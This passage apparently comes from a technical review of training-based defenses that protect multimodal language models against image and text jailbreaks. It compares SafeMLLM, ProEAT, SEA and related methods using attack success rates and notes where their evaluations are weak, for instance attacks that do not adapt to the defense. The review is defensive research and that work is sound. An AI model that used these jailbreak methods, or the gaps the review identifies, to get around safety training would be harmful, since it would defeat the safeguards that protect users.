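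The complete pixel method gave the strongest protection but made the models less useful, lowering MM-Vet scores from 29.9 to 24.2 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 43.1 to 37.6 for LLaVA-1.6. Perturbing only the loss lowered scores no more than ordinary DPO did. Yin and colleagues reported no comparable drop in MM-Vet for the same LLaVA-1.5 7B, but they scored the untrained model at 32.2 instead of 29.9, so MM-Vet scores vary by a couple of points between labs. A drop of more than five points is probably real. Weng and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes the model more conservative. They chose the weight of the ordinary questions by balancing attack success against false alarms on MM-Vet itself.

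Plots of the language model's last-layer activations suggest what changed. In the original LLaVA-1.5, the activations for harmful requests cluster together, and adding an optimized image moves them toward those for harmless requests. In the adversarially trained models, they stay near the harmful cluster even with the image added, but in a model with ordinary safety finetuning they don't. The plots show only two of thousands of dimensions, so they support this explanation but don't prove it.

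### Searching for real suffixes instead

Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, perturbed real inputs, changing pixels within a radius of 8/255 and optimizing appended tokens with 20 rounds of GCG. Their method, ProEAT (renamed E²AT in a later version of the paper), first trains the connecting network so that a perturbed image gives nearly the same vectors as the clean one, then trains that network and the language model together to refuse.

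They also tried embedding perturbations in place of the suffix search. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of two kinds of jailbreak with images against LLaVA-1.5, and the average over those two plus three kinds of text jailbreak. Accuracy is measured on a benchmark of ordinary questions.

| Training | FigStep | Harmful keywords in images | Average of five | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
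| None | 36 | 32 | 45 | 54.5 |
| Pixels and suffix search, main results | 18 | 0 | 5 | 57.7 |
| Pixels and suffix search, ablation study | 7 | 27 | 7 | 57.7 |
| Pixels and embedding perturbations | 41 | 0 | 12 | 54.1 |

The embedding version looks worse on average, mainly because it gave no protection against FigStep. But the two rows for pixels and suffix search appear to describe the same setting, and they differ by 11 and 27 points on the two image attacks. Variation that large between runs or evaluations makes the gap between 7% and 12% hard to interpret. All the versions blocked most text jailbreaks.

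In an ablation on Bunny, a 4-billion-parameter model, training on suffixes alone left the average attack success rate at 27%, the same as without any defense. Training on perturbed pixels alone lowered it to 7%, and text jailbreaks also succeeded less often. In SafeMLLM's ablation, the vectors in front of the request mattered more. Together, these results suggest that perturbations on the image side are especially useful, though both come from small models and single runs.

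Lu and colleagues also tested a robust image encoder of the FARE type. It lowered FigStep's success rate on LLaVA only from 36% to 34%. This is expected because such an encoder preserves any words in a clean picture.

### Stand-in images without an adversary

Free embeddings can also help with safety training without a worst-case search. Collecting harmful images with matching questions and safe answers is expensive, and good generators are scarce for some kinds of input, such as audio. *SEA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) therefore optimizes an embedding instead of finding an image. It starts from the encoder's output for a blank image and changes it by gradient steps until the frozen model describes the desired content, such as a dangerous object. This takes at most 24 seconds per embedding on one consumer GPU. The embedding is then paired with a request that no longer names the object,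 and the model is trained to answer safely.

SEA's gradient steps lower the loss on a chosen description, whereas SafeMLLM's raise the chance of a harmful reply. Training on SEA's embeddings teaches the model to recognize harmful content in an image, but does not prepare it for an optimized attack. Like SafeMLLM, SEA assumes that a vector no image produces can replace an image in training. In UniGame's results for ordinary questions, however, training on decoded images beat training on perturbed embeddings. Learning to refuse may require less realistic training data than learning to answer questions.

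SEA also covers video and audio, which SafeMLLM and Adversary-Aware DPO leave out. This gap is serious because Qwen2-VL 7B gave unsafe answers to 6% of harmful requests in text but 71% when a video carried the harmful phrase. The freely optimized embeddings that SafeMLLM places before the request could represent a video as easily as an image, but the paper leaves other kinds of input to future work.

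### Attackers who know the defense

Yin et al. and Weng et al. both attacked their finished models with access to the weights, which is a harder test than most. Among 65 studies of attacks on multimodal models, Jain et al. counted 16 in which the attacker has the weights and 36 in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs. But an attacker with the weights may still not adapt to the defense, which would mean studying how the model was trained and looking for what the training missed.

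SafeMLLM trains against compliant openings, and three of the four attacks with weight access, ImgJP, GCG and AutoDAN, search for inputs that produce such openings. The fourth, VAA, instead optimizes an image over 5,000 steps to elicit toxic text, and it succeeded on at most one of 40 requests per model. That's encouraging, but VAA and ImgJP each use one image for all requests, and ImgJP ran for only 100 steps, while Schlarmann and colleagues used 10,000 in some of their attacks on LLaVA. A longer search for a separate image per request would be a more demanding test. The tests also leave out PAIR, the attack that some CAT models resisted least.

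Lu and colleagues test ProEAT against what they call adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defense. On LLaVA, attack success over 100 attempts fell from 68% to 2% for BAP, which perturbs the image and text together, from 98% to 8% for GCG, and from 100% to 8% for AutoDAN. However, they describe no changes to these existing methods that would exploit knowledge of ProEAT, so the test measures resistance to strong standard attacks. They acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks may appear.

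Defenses that add noise when the model is in use face the same problem. *SmoothGuard* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) runs a model on an image and nine noisy copies of it, groups the ten answers by similarity and returns one from the larger group. Without any training, this lowered the success rate of an optimized image on LLaVA-1.5 from 41% to 24%, but the attacker had not accounted for the noise when optimizing the image. Adversarial training achieved much larger reductions in other tests, although the attacks and judges differed.

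On the newer Qwen2.5-VL, the same kind of attack succeeded only 3.5% of the time without any defense. SafeMLLM's and Adversary-Aware DPO's results come from models released in 2023 and early 2024, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Newer models may have less to gain from these defenses, or may resist only this particular attack.

*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026), an overview of defenses, lists heavy computation and poor generalization to other attacks as the main drawbacks of defending a model through training. SafeMLLM took four hours on one GPU, which suggests that the computation is manageable for small models. Poor generalization matters most for models with public weights, the case Yin and colleagues had in mind, but their six attacks don't include the unlimited embedding attack that broke every CAT model.
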